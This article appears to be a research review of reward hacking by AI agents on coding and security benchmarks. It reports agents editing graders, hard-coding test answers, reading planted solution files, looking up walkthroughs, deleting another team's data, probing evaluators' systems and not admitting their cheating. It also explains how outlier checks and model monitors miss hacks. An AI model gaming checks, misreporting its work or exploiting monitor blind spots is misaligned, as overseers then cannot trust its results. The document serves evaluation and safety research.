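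A tester who inspects every result above ten times examines 1,098 results and finds 1,000 hacks. The other 1,000 hacks are spread among 98,902 results, so finding them would take about 99 inspections per hack. Stopping after the first group would be reasonable, but it would leave half of the hacks undetected.

The low figure for moderate results depends on hacking being rare. If 20 percent of all results were hacked, about 11 percent of results near 1.5 times would be hacks. In Kouremetis's tests, more than a third of the passes involved cheating, even though a pass is an ordinary result on such a benchmark. An unremarkable score is therefore reassuring only if the tester has other reason to think the model seldom hacks.

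### Searching through many candidates

Many systems generate hundreds of candidate programs and keep the one with the highest score. This makes a rare hack much more likely to end up as the reported result.

Suppose each candidate has a 0.5 percent chance of being a hack, independently of the others. The chance that a search over 1,000 candidates contains at least one is:

**1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent**

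On average, the search will contain five hacks. Under the earlier assumptions, two or three of them will show a speed-up of more than ten times, and so will about one of the 995 honest candidates. If honest and hacked scores above that level are similar, the winner will be a hack about 70 percent of the time, even though only one candidate in 200 is a hack.

A shorter search is less likely to contain a hack, but the risk adds up over many tasks. Sakana's system tried 40 versions of each kernel. At the same illustrative rate of 0.5 percent, each search would have an 18 percent chance of containing a hack, so about 45 of 250 searches would contain one.

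Real candidates are not independent. In an evolutionary search, the best programs become examples for the next round, so a successful hack can spread. Because hacks then tend to occur together, any one search is less likely to contain a hack for a given overall rate of hacking, but a search that contains one may contain many.

Zhao and colleagues recorded a clear case of such selection in SpecBench. The software managing the run discarded a real C compiler and kept a table of stored answers that passed more of the visible tests. In their earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, proxy scores rose without gains on the real task roughly twice as often at 100 steps as at 10, though many of those results involved no cheating.

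Companies select among results again when they decide which ones to announce. A kernel measured as 100 times faster is more likely to appear in a press release than one measured as 5 percent faster, and its speedup is also more likely to come from a hack.

### Why Poolside noticed so quickly

Poolside's case seems to contradict much of this, because the staff suspected a hack as soon as they saw the score on Monday morning. They did so even though the benchmark gave only passes and failures and the result was good news for the company. The score of about 64 percent was high enough for first place on the leaderboard, but it was not impossible.

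The score rose 20 points in one weekend, and the staff could compare it with the model's scores on other benchmarks, which had not gone up.

This is also compatible with the World Bank experiment, because Ferman and Finamor varied whether a result was expected, not whether anyone wanted it. Poolside's jump and Wafer's speed-ups were welcome but unexpected. A hack is probably hardest to find when the result is both welcome and expected, as a gain of two or three points would have been.

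Poolside's staff had another reason to look closely. They were still training the model, so a false gain would have meant teaching it to copy answers. They could find the cause easily because they had the transcripts and someone had reported the same leak in SWE-Bench Pro the year before.

Outsiders can spot hacked results just as quickly if they have access to the evidence. Clark recounts that an X user found Sakana's problem by examining kernels the company had released. The developer's project page for *IQuest-Coder-V1* has the complete SWE-bench Verified transcripts and the code to repeat the test. Without such material, readers could have doubted the 81.4 percent score but would have had no way to show what was wrong with it.

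Poolside's quick discovery was also incomplete. The jump led staff to the later commits in the code history, but they found the other ways the agents reached published answers only by reviewing samples of transcripts, partly with the help of AI agents.

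## How hacks are detected and how many are missed

Evaluators have six main ways to look for hacks.

| Method | Evidence | What triggers a flag | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier inspection | Scores | An unusually high result | Failed hacks, and hacks with ordinary scores |
| Held-out tests | The finished work | Passing the visible tests but failing hidden ones | Hacks that pass the hidden tests too |
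| File-change checks | Test files and grading code | An edit or deletion | Hacks that leave those files alone |
| Model monitor | The transcript or the finished code | Steps that look like cheating | Unfamiliar hacks, and single steps in long transcripts |
| Human review | Usually runs that another method has flagged | A reviewer's judgement | Hacks that no earlier method flagged |
| Planted hacks | A log of access to bait files | Opening or changing the bait | Every other kind of hack |

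An evaluator can count a detection method's false alarms by checking everything it flags. Misses are harder to count because nobody knows how many hacks the runs contain, but an evaluator can estimate them by using two methods on the same runs and comparing the results.

### Two searches of the same runs

To find reward hacks in its set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR inspected outliers and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a monitor. The monitor flagged suspicious steps in the transcripts and estimated how likely it was that the agent had cheated on purpose. Both methods raised many false alarms, so METR's staff checked the flagged runs by hand.

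Both methods found the same two hacks. The monitor alone found two others, and outlier inspection alone found one.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. Outlier inspection found two of the monitor's four hacks, or half. If it also found half of all the hacks, its three finds imply a total of six:

**3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6**

The two methods found five hacks between them, so one hack would have escaped both. This is only a rough guess because the numbers are so small, and it assumes that a hack one method misses is no harder for the other to find. If some hacks are hard for both to find, the true total is higher. METR says it may have undercounted considerably, though it also calls its monitor crude and thinks a much better one is possible.

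### Held-out tests and file changes

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three automatic methods of detecting hacks on 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The researchers gave the problems to three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI), which could read and edit the visible tests. They held back 30 percent of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and treated any program that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one as a suspected hack.

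This flagged 14 programs. Seven were hacks and three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

The paper's results add up to 14 confirmed hacks. The held-out tests caught seven, another four passed those tests, and the remaining three failed even the visible tests. For example, Claude Code sometimes hard-coded the answers to a few tests and still failed the rest.

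Most of the 14 hacks came from nine problems with unreasonable tests. One of these problems asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but the grader accepted only one of the many valid pairs. On the other problems, only one hack passed the held-out tests. In that case, Gemini edited the test script but also wrote a correct program.

The file-change check flagged that edit and five deletions, all by Gemini. In the deletions, Gemini removed the test files after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. All six alerts correctly identified file changes, but none of those changes had raised a score. The check also missed every hard-coded answer, because an agent can hard-code answers without changing the test files.

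CAISI found similarly harmless edits by o4-mini on eight SWE-bench Verified tasks, where the harness resets the tests before grading.

An evaluator can check whether tampering changed a score by recomputing it with a clean copy of the grader, as Atinafu and Cohen did. Few harnesses keep enough information to determine this after the run. *BenchShield* (2026) reports hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs, but the ordinary records were almost never enough to establish whether the hack had affected the score.

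### Model monitors

The third method in *EVILGENIE* was a model judge, GPT-5, which read the problem and the finished program, then classed the program as a hack, a partial shortcut or a legitimate attempt. Codex and Claude Code had submitted 308 programs, including about a dozen known hacks. GPT-5 missed two of these hacks and wrongly flagged three other programs. Both misses were on problems with an incorrect test, which the judge had not seen. Only one of the three false alarms was on a problem with sound tests.

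Held-out tests added little to GPT-5's judgments. Whenever a program failed only the held-out tests and GPT-5 had classified it as legitimate, the classification was correct. But the researchers reviewed only 27 cases in full, nearly all because an automatic method had flagged them, and spot-checked some of the rest. A hack that no method detected would probably not be counted among the misses. Contest programs are also short and have a clear purpose, and Gabor and colleagues note that model judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*.

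Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs by GPT-5, and its monitor missed 16.7 percent of hacks and flagged 4.6 percent of honest runs. If those rates apply to all 789 runs, the monitor caught 15 hacks, missed three and flagged about 35 honest runs, so only about three in ten flags were correct.

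CAISI tries to reduce such errors by giving its monitors more information. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a CAISI system in which three models review each transcript, along with its score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and lists the messages that a person should check. CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

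CAISI's staff began with reviewer models that flagged too much, including every internet search. Staff could remove false alarms later, but might never have learned about a hack the reviewers missed. CAISI says that giving the reviewers the intended solution helped a great deal on security puzzles, where they had mistaken proper solutions for shortcuts. It does not report what share of hacks the reviewers missed.

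A monitor also has to tell a hack from an honest failure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested this with a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent's score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The agent can reach 100 percent dishonestly by doing half the orders and removing the rest from the list, or honestly by trying every order but getting half of them wrong.

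Kezendirane labelled each run by replaying it in a simulator and undoing any suspected trick to see whether the score fell, so the labels did not depend on a model's assessment. Of the 60 runs, 14 contained attempted hacks and 35 were honest failures.

| Detector | Hack attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for any false gain in score | 4 | 0 |
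| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for two known hacks | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for any false gain in score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, one for each known hack | 14 | 1 |

Rewording the small Llama model's instructions made it miss fewer hacks but raise many more false alarms. The stronger Gemini model did better, and the fixed rules did best because Kezendirane had written them for exactly these hacks.

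Another trick, which no rule covered, was to add unnecessary orders to the list and complete them. An agent that has finished two of four orders scores 50 percent. If it adds and completes two more, it has finished four of six and scores 67 percent, with no progress on the original list. In 30 scripted runs with this trick, Gemini usually described the extra orders accurately but never flagged them, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. Llama flagged all 25 runs in the second batch when it had the full log, but its explanations described actions that had not happened. This is one artificial task with few runs, but it shows that a monitor can describe a hack accurately without flagging it, or flag one for the wrong reason.

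A monitor can also read the agent's private reasoning. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR's classifier scored 2,752 earlier queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the 15 with the highest scores and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR staff confirmed that the classifier correctly identified reasoning about hacks, but 10 random examples are too few to show how many it missed. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning.

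### One command among hundreds

Finding the exact step where a hack happened is harder than judging a short program. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of detection at Meta with HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. A monitor reads each whole transcript and lists the commands it flags as part of a hack. The median transcript has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. In one kind of hack, the agent edits the grader to keep its best result instead of the average.

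Li and colleagues score each list in three ways:

**precision = hacking commands flagged ÷ all commands flagged**

**recall = hacking commands flagged ÷ all hacking commands**

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Precision falls when the monitor raises a false alarm, and recall falls when it misses a hacking command. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. If a transcript contains one hacking command and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, precision is 50 percent, recall is 100 percent and F1 is about 67 percent. If the monitor flags only the innocent command, all three are zero.

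Claude Opus 5 was the best of the eight monitors, with an average precision of 69.68 percent, recall of 72.64 percent and F1 of 64.88 percent. The F1 is lower than the 71 percent or so that the average precision and recall would give, because Li and colleagues calculate F1 for each transcript before averaging. Meta's Muse Wonder came second with an F1 of 61.47 percent, and the other six scored between 32.33 and 52.99 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly as many hacking commands as Opus 5 but flagged more innocent ones, with a precision of 54.84 percent.

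A monitor that correctly flags a run as hacked but points to the wrong command gets zero for that transcript, so an F1 of 64.88 doesn't mean that Opus 5 fails to detect a third of hacked runs. HackBench can't measure how often monitors flag runs that contain no hack, because every transcript in it contains one.

Only 41 of the transcripts contain natural hacks, which agents came up with during their work. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates, which people then checked, so the set excludes any natural hacks that GPT-5.6 Sol missed. For the other 128 transcripts, a model inserted hacking commands into existing runs and adjusted the later output to match. The inserted hacks have exact labels, but they may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

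### What human reviewers can settle

METR, CAISI and Gabor and colleagues all had people check what automatic methods had flagged. This removes false alarms but doesn't recover hacks that the automatic methods missed. Human reviewers also miss faults. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built model-based scanners for four kinds of benchmark fault, including access to the answers. The scanners found some faults that would have been difficult or impossible for human reviewers to identify unaided. On the final test set, the reviewers could see the scanners' output before giving their own verdicts, so their agreement with the scanners is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

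Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts someone must check, without finding a fault, to rule out a fault rate of 5 percent or more. The answer depends on how many faults the checker would notice. They assumed that a person notices 80 percent and a scanner 50 percent, which gives about 75 transcripts for the person and 120 for the scanner. At a fault rate of 5 percent, the scanner has a 2.5 percent chance of detecting a fault in any one transcript, so the chance that it finds nothing in 120 is:

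**(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹²⁰ ≈ 5 percent**

Ruling out a 1 percent rate with the same confidence would take about 600 transcripts. Both figures assume the scanner's misses are random. If it never recognises a particular kind of hack, as Gemini never recognised the extra orders, scanning more transcripts will not reveal it.

### Planted hacks that log themselves

Another approach is to plant a hack in the environment and record whether the agent uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues did this with text games such as Wordle in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). They gave the agent a small file system with the answer hidden in one file, and their software recorded a hack if the agent opened that file. They also planted bugs. In one version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the program allowed a larger disk on top of a smaller one, against the rules.

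Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*) applied the method to 89 terminal tasks. They copied each task's solution and tests into a folder the agent could reach, and used software to log whenever these files were read or changed. Given no warning about shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol opened planted files in 34.5 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 47.7 percent.

The log shows whether an agent opened a file, but not why it did or whether the contents helped. An agent may open an unfamiliar folder just to see what it contains. The folder has a notice that it holds reference solutions and tests, but no instruction to keep out. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the full solution, said so in its final report, and offered to do the task again without it. The log records this as a hack, just as it would if the agent had copied the answer and not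 reported it.

The researchers call their rates lower bounds because agents may also use hacks that nobody planted. That description is reasonable for the modified tasks if opening the answer files always counts as hacking. The rates may not be lower bounds for the original tasks, which have no folder of answers to find.

Hacking rates can differ between tests even for the same models. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. All four hacked at least 78 percent of the tasks on *ImpossibleBench* but at most 2 percent on *EVILGENIE*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often when there were planted files and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. How often a model opens an answer file evidently doesn't predict well how often it will write code to satisfy a wrong test.

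### Three audits of Cybench

Three groups have audited agents' attempts at Cybench, whose security puzzles have walkthroughs online, for reward hacking. NIST reports that CAISI found 0.3 percent. The Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) found 3.4 percent, according to Kouremetis, whose audit at the security company Dreadnode found 37.1 percent. These figures are shares of different things, so they do not show a rapid rise.

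| | CAISI | Meerkat | Dreadnode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Reported rate | 0.3 percent | 3.4 percent (16 of 464) | 37.1 percent (78 of 210) |
| Share of what | All logged runs | Successful runs | Successful runs without an anti-cheating instruction |
| What counted | Cheating that led to the solution | Use of public walkthroughs, or overwritten tests | Any sign of cheating in a successful run |
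| Models with hacked passes | 2 | 4 | 20 of 22 |

Dreadnode audited 1,518 transcripts, of which 506 came from runs without an instruction against cheating. Of those 506 runs, 78 (15.4 percent) were hacked passes. Of all 1,495 valid transcripts, including those in which instructions had reduced the cheating, 119 (8.0 percent) were hacked passes. Dreadnode could therefore have reported a headline figure of 37, 15 or 8 percent from the same audit.

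Even 15.4 percent is about fifty times CAISI's rate. One likely reason is that Dreadnode gave its agents tools for searching and reading the web, while CAISI's agents had to reach walkthroughs through the terminal or Python. Dreadnode also used 23 medium-difficulty puzzles, compared with CAISI's 40 tasks, and tested mostly newer models. The only model in both audits, DeepSeek's R1-0528, had no hacked passes in either, and it passed nothing in Dreadnode's runs without an instruction. The audits therefore can't show whether any given model has become more likely to cheat.

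The counting rules differed as well. CAISI counted a run only if cheating had led directly to the solution. Dreadnode counted a pass as hacked if, for example, the agent had searched for a puzzle by name, even if nobody had confirmed that it downloaded a walkthrough. Some of those agents may have found nothing useful and solved the puzzle themselves. CAISI also found many failed attempts to cheat, which its 0.3 percent figure leaves out. In one of its comparisons, all 14 models tried to guess the secret string on at least one puzzle, and none ever succeeded.

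Dreadnode's detection had four stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first checked each transcript for hacks, and a program then searched it for suspicious patterns, such as the name of a security competition in a web search. When the two disagreed, Claude reviewed the action in context, and a person decided the cases that were still unresolved. Dreadnode added the later stages after finding that the model judge missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. The pattern search wrongly flagged commands that agents had used legitimately to attack the target. Dreadnode did not measure its judge's error rate on this task before the study, so nobody knows how many hacks the four stages missed.

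The three figures show that the cheating rate in one audit reveals little about the rate in another setup, but they are not evidence of a trend. CAISI found that only two models cheated successfully on Cybench. When Dreadnode gave newer models web tools and no rule against looking up solutions, 21 of 22 tried to cheat. An evaluator relying on the earlier 0.3 percent rate would have had no reason to expect that result.

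## How often current models hack, and what changes the rate

Recent tests have found hacking in anywhere from none to all of a model's attempts, depending on the model and the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs, such as searching logs or speeding up code, that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, covers 20 models in 25 work scenarios. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could see each other's work. The table lists their results alongside those of groups already mentioned.

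| Tester and date | Models | Task | What counted | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | o3 | HCAST software tasks | Runs with a hack | 0.7 |
| METR, 2025 | o3 | RE-Bench research tasks | Runs with a hack | Over 30 |
| Thaman, 2026 | 13 models | Multi-step jobs, no internet | Steps or chains of steps with a logged hack | 0 to 13.9 |
| AISI, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and others | Security puzzles | Runs with an attempt | Above 0 for every model |
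| Kouremetis, July 2026 | 22 models | 23 Cybench puzzles, no warning | Runs with an attempt | 0 to 65.2 |
| Roth and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 terminal tasks, no warning | Runs that opened planted files | 34.5 |
| Roth and colleagues, August 2026 | Four models | *ImpossibleBench* | Tasks hacked | 78 to 100 |
| Vaid, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone | Programming with a faulty test | Agents whose code passed the faulty test | 7 |
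| Gray Swan, December 2026 | 20 models | 25 work scenarios | Runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios | 0.8 (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

These rates can't be combined into one ranking. METR's two figures, which Kouremetis cites, are from the same year but differ by a factor of more than 40. METR reported hacks in almost every run of one RE-Bench task, which involves speeding up a training script without changing the model it produces. A model's average rate therefore depends heavily on how many such tasks a test contains.

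The testers also count different things. AISI and Kouremetis include failed attempts, while Vaid counts only code that passed. Gray Swan's definition includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Most coding benchmarks could not record that deletion.

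Even within one test, small differences between models mean little. Kouremetis ran each model once on each puzzle under each instruction and estimates that chance can change a model's result by about four of the 23 puzzles. Gray Swan gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the models near the top may be due to chance.

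### Reinforcement learning

Thaman's best evidence on the causes of hacking comes from two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 was trained mainly to imitate example answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning. On the same tasks with the same tools, V3's hacking rate was 0.6 percent and R1-Zero's was 13.9 percent.

The overall gap is well outside the margin of error, but Thaman's breakdown by type of task is harder to accept. It gives V3 a rate of 0.4 percent on data processing. Measuring a rate that low would take more than 200 observations, but the paper describes ten instances of six steps each, plus some chains. The two models also differ in all their training after the base stage, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

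*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after this kind of training, in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a customer-service agent has to send every customer a link for rating its work, and it games the rating if it leaves the link out more often for angry customers. Hacking rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent of the earlier rate. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

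Part of that rise may come from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the models without the extra training sometimes got too little done in the harder settings to have any chance of hacking. The effect has the same direction in both studies, but its size varies widely. In Nishimura-Gasparian's study, the hacking rates of DeepSeek V3 and the finished R1 model differed by only 56 percent, whereas in Thaman's test R1-Zero's rate was about 23 times V3's.

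Training on a task that can be hacked has a clearer effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models on such a task and then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate was 3 percent after it learned from examples and 17 percent after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 3 percent at the start to 38 percent after both stages.

Developers can try to stop a hack from earning reward during training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that found new ways to reach published fixes late in training, after the developers had dealt with the leak in the code history. Agents needed the network to install software and read documentation, so the developers could not cut it off. Instead, they improved the software that blocked these attempts, then read transcripts and found that the hacks had effectively disappeared.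 This fits the idea that agents keep hacking because it earns reward. But the blocker also prevents the hacks directly, so their absence in training doesn't show that the model would avoid published fixes without it.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce a model that hacks. Thaman found no hacks by Claude Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5 on the standard tasks. He classes both as models trained with reinforcement learning as only one part of a broader process. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that Thaman places closer to the reasoning models, hacked at a rate of 3.9 percent. The difference could reflect less reinforcement learning in the newer models, or better safeguards against rewarding hacks. Outsiders can't tell which without the training records.

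### Task difficulty and a visible grader

Thaman also made each task harder by adding data, decoys and tighter limits, without changing the available shortcuts. The typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23. All 13 models hacked more often on the harder versions. o3's rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5's from zero to 1.2 percent. The increase for Opus alone could be chance, but an increase in all 13 models is very unlikely to be. Roth and colleagues likewise found more hacking on tasks that took models longer. Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, so agents often weren't turning to the answer files as a last resort.

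Hacking also rose when Thaman linked tasks into chains, to an average of 8.1 percent for chains of five. Some of the rise is expected because a longer chain offers more chances to hack. A constant risk of 1.7 percent per step would give about the same rate over five steps, but it would not explain why the rate jumped between four steps and five. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first one graded on data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer check its own work.

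Tasks with no honest solution can lead to much more hacking. AISI once set a security task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems.

The rate also depends on how much of the grader the agent can see. In Thaman's standard setup, files meant for the grader sat near the task's input files. In one run, o3 had to extract a list of records from a 50 MB log. It listed the folder, found a file containing the answer and copied it, which took two tool calls instead of the roughly eight needed to do the extraction. Restricting access to files lowered the hacking rate by 36.9 percent, and protecting the grader's files and checking submissions more strictly lowered it by 41.5 percent. With all protections in place, the rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed (83.2 to 82.8 percent).

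### Telling the model not to cheat

An instruction is easy to add and can greatly reduce hacking. Kouremetis ran the 22 models on the same puzzles under three conditions: no warning, a request to solve them legitimately, and a list of banned actions with a threat of automatic failure.

| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating (%) | Hacked passes | Solve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 78 of 210 | 26.1 |
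| Solve it legitimately | 18.6 | 30 of 204 | 36.0 |
| Listed bans and a threat of failure | 8.5 | 11 of 185 | 34.4 |

The solve rate rose when models were warned not to cheat, so some could evidently solve puzzles they had cheated on without a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat most often when unwarned, on 15 of 23 puzzles (65.2 percent), but never did so under the strictest warning. Grok 4.20's rate fell only from 52.2 to 43.5 percent.

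The warnings worked mainly against web searches. Runs in which an agent searched the web for the solution fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which an agent looked for the answer in its test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the test environment only after the strictest warning. In eight runs across the two warned conditions, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

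It is less certain whether warnings made some models cheat more. Kouremetis writes in a summary for Dreadnode that they backfired on four models, but the full paper treats these increases as noise. The largest was for Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on seven puzzles without a warning and on 16 with the milder warning. Those 16 came from unusually long sessions, and the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

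Roth and colleagues saw a similar increase in another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A vague warning about a possible vulnerability raised its hacking rate from 47.7 to 59.8 percent, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 34.5 to 15.9 percent. A 12-point rise on 89 tasks could be chance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate in Kouremetis's study was the same under all three instructions. Naming the forbidden folder reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to zero and Gemini's to 16.3 percent. GLM-5.2's reasoning under that ban included the argument that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

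Evaluators can name only the hacks they already know about, so Roth and colleagues regard the vague warning as the most realistic. Letting agents skip what they can't do can also reduce hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked agents to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. When the instructions told agents to skip anything they could not do, Grok 4 invented a summary of the missing article in 7 percent of runs, and every other model did so in fewer than 3 percent. The same kind of option worked less well on coding problems with an incorrect test.

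### Other agents

In experiments, Vaid varied what an agent could see of its teammates' work. Each programming problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the test.

GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. A further experiment showed that this cheating, which Vaid describes as emerging spontaneously in teams, was caused by one sentence in their instructions. Agents in teams were told that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

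Seeing a teammate's cheat had a much larger effect. When the shared record listed a cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96 to 68 percent. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one.

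A recorded cheat's label and its code may influence agents in different ways. A label of "accepted" suggests that cheating is allowed, and some agents gave that as their reason. But every honest solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat's code showed agents how to pass. Warnings from honest teammates helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82 percent did if the record had already labelled it accepted.

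The evidence on whether cheating carries over to new problems is mixed. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

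Most of these results come from GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for Anthropic's models in general. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

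### Do stronger models hack more?

*ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally cheated more. Cursor's results suggest the same pattern for Claude models but not for GPT models, since sealing the harness lowered Opus 4.8's score far more than Opus 4.6's. In *SpecBench*, by contrast, weaker models had larger gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests. AISI and Kouremetis found no clear trend.

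Much of this disagreement comes from what the tests measure. *ImpossibleBench* has no honest way to pass, so extra skill can only help a model hack or recognise the problem and stop. Most of the *SpecBench* gap came from unfinished work, and models that program better leave less unfinished. On tasks with an honest solution, skill can either make a hack easier to find or make it unnecessary.

Thaman's results show that ability alone doesn't determine how often a model hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9 percent, yet their hacking rates were zero and 11.8 percent. This supports AISI's conclusion that training methods substantially affect cheating. Raising reasoning effort had a small effect in the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. All six models hacked more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference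 was within the margin of error.

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models do well on Gray Swan's test, and the two companies' models have the seven lowest hacking rates. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 percent, down from 14.1 percent for Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. A recent model can still have a high rate, as xAI's Grok 4.7 did at 50.9 percent. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

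OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags cover more than reward hacking. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a limit on its alignment results.

### Fewer hacks, or better hidden ones

METR has warned that a fall in detected hacks could mean either that models hack less or that they hide it better. Asking the models is not a reliable way to find out. According to Kouremetis, METR found in 2025 that models showed awareness that their hacks went against what users wanted. When AISI asked newer models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not consistently admit their attempts to cheat, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called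 it allowed.

AISI suggests that some models that gave such answers may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied. It counts actions outside a task's scope as cheating, and these are easier to misjudge than replacing a grader. The reasoning a model writes during a run is also incomplete evidence. Thaman found that models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72 percent of their hacks, usually as a sensible way to save time, but AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning.

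Tests with planted answer files, or with tasks that have no honest solution, can help explain a drop in the number of hacks that monitors flag, because these tests don't rely on a monitor's judgement. If the hacking rate on them also falls, models are probably hacking less. If it doesn't, the monitors may be missing more. Models must also be unable to recognise the tests, or they may behave well only during them.

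Vaid's problems were of this kind, so Claude Opus 5.5's 84 reports of the faulty test in 84 attempts are good evidence that its restraint there was real. The comparable evidence for OpenAI's models is older. GPT-5.6 Sol opened planted files in about a third of its runs without a warning and hacked at least 78 percent of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks that Roth and colleagues gave it. Those results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so we can't tell from them whether its 0.8 percent rate would hold up on the same tests.

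## What hacking does to a reported gain

An evaluator who finds hacked runs still has to decide how to score them. Suppose a model makes *N* attempts at a benchmark, with *c* clean passes and *h* hacked ones. The table shows the three usual choices, with *N* = 100, *c* = 40 and *h* = 20.

| Hacked passes count as | Formula | Score | Share of the hacked tasks the model is assumed able to solve honestly |
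|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | c ÷ N | 40 percent | None |
| Successes | (c + h) ÷ N | 60 percent | All |
| Excluded | c ÷ (N − h) | 50 percent | The same as for the other attempts |

The last column matters because a model may hack a task it could have solved. If *s* is the share of the hacked tasks it would have solved honestly, its score without hacking would be:

**(c + sh) ÷ N**

Nobody can measure *s* from the runs, because the model never made those honest attempts. If reviewers caught every hack and the clean passes are correct, the score must lie between 40 and 60 percent.

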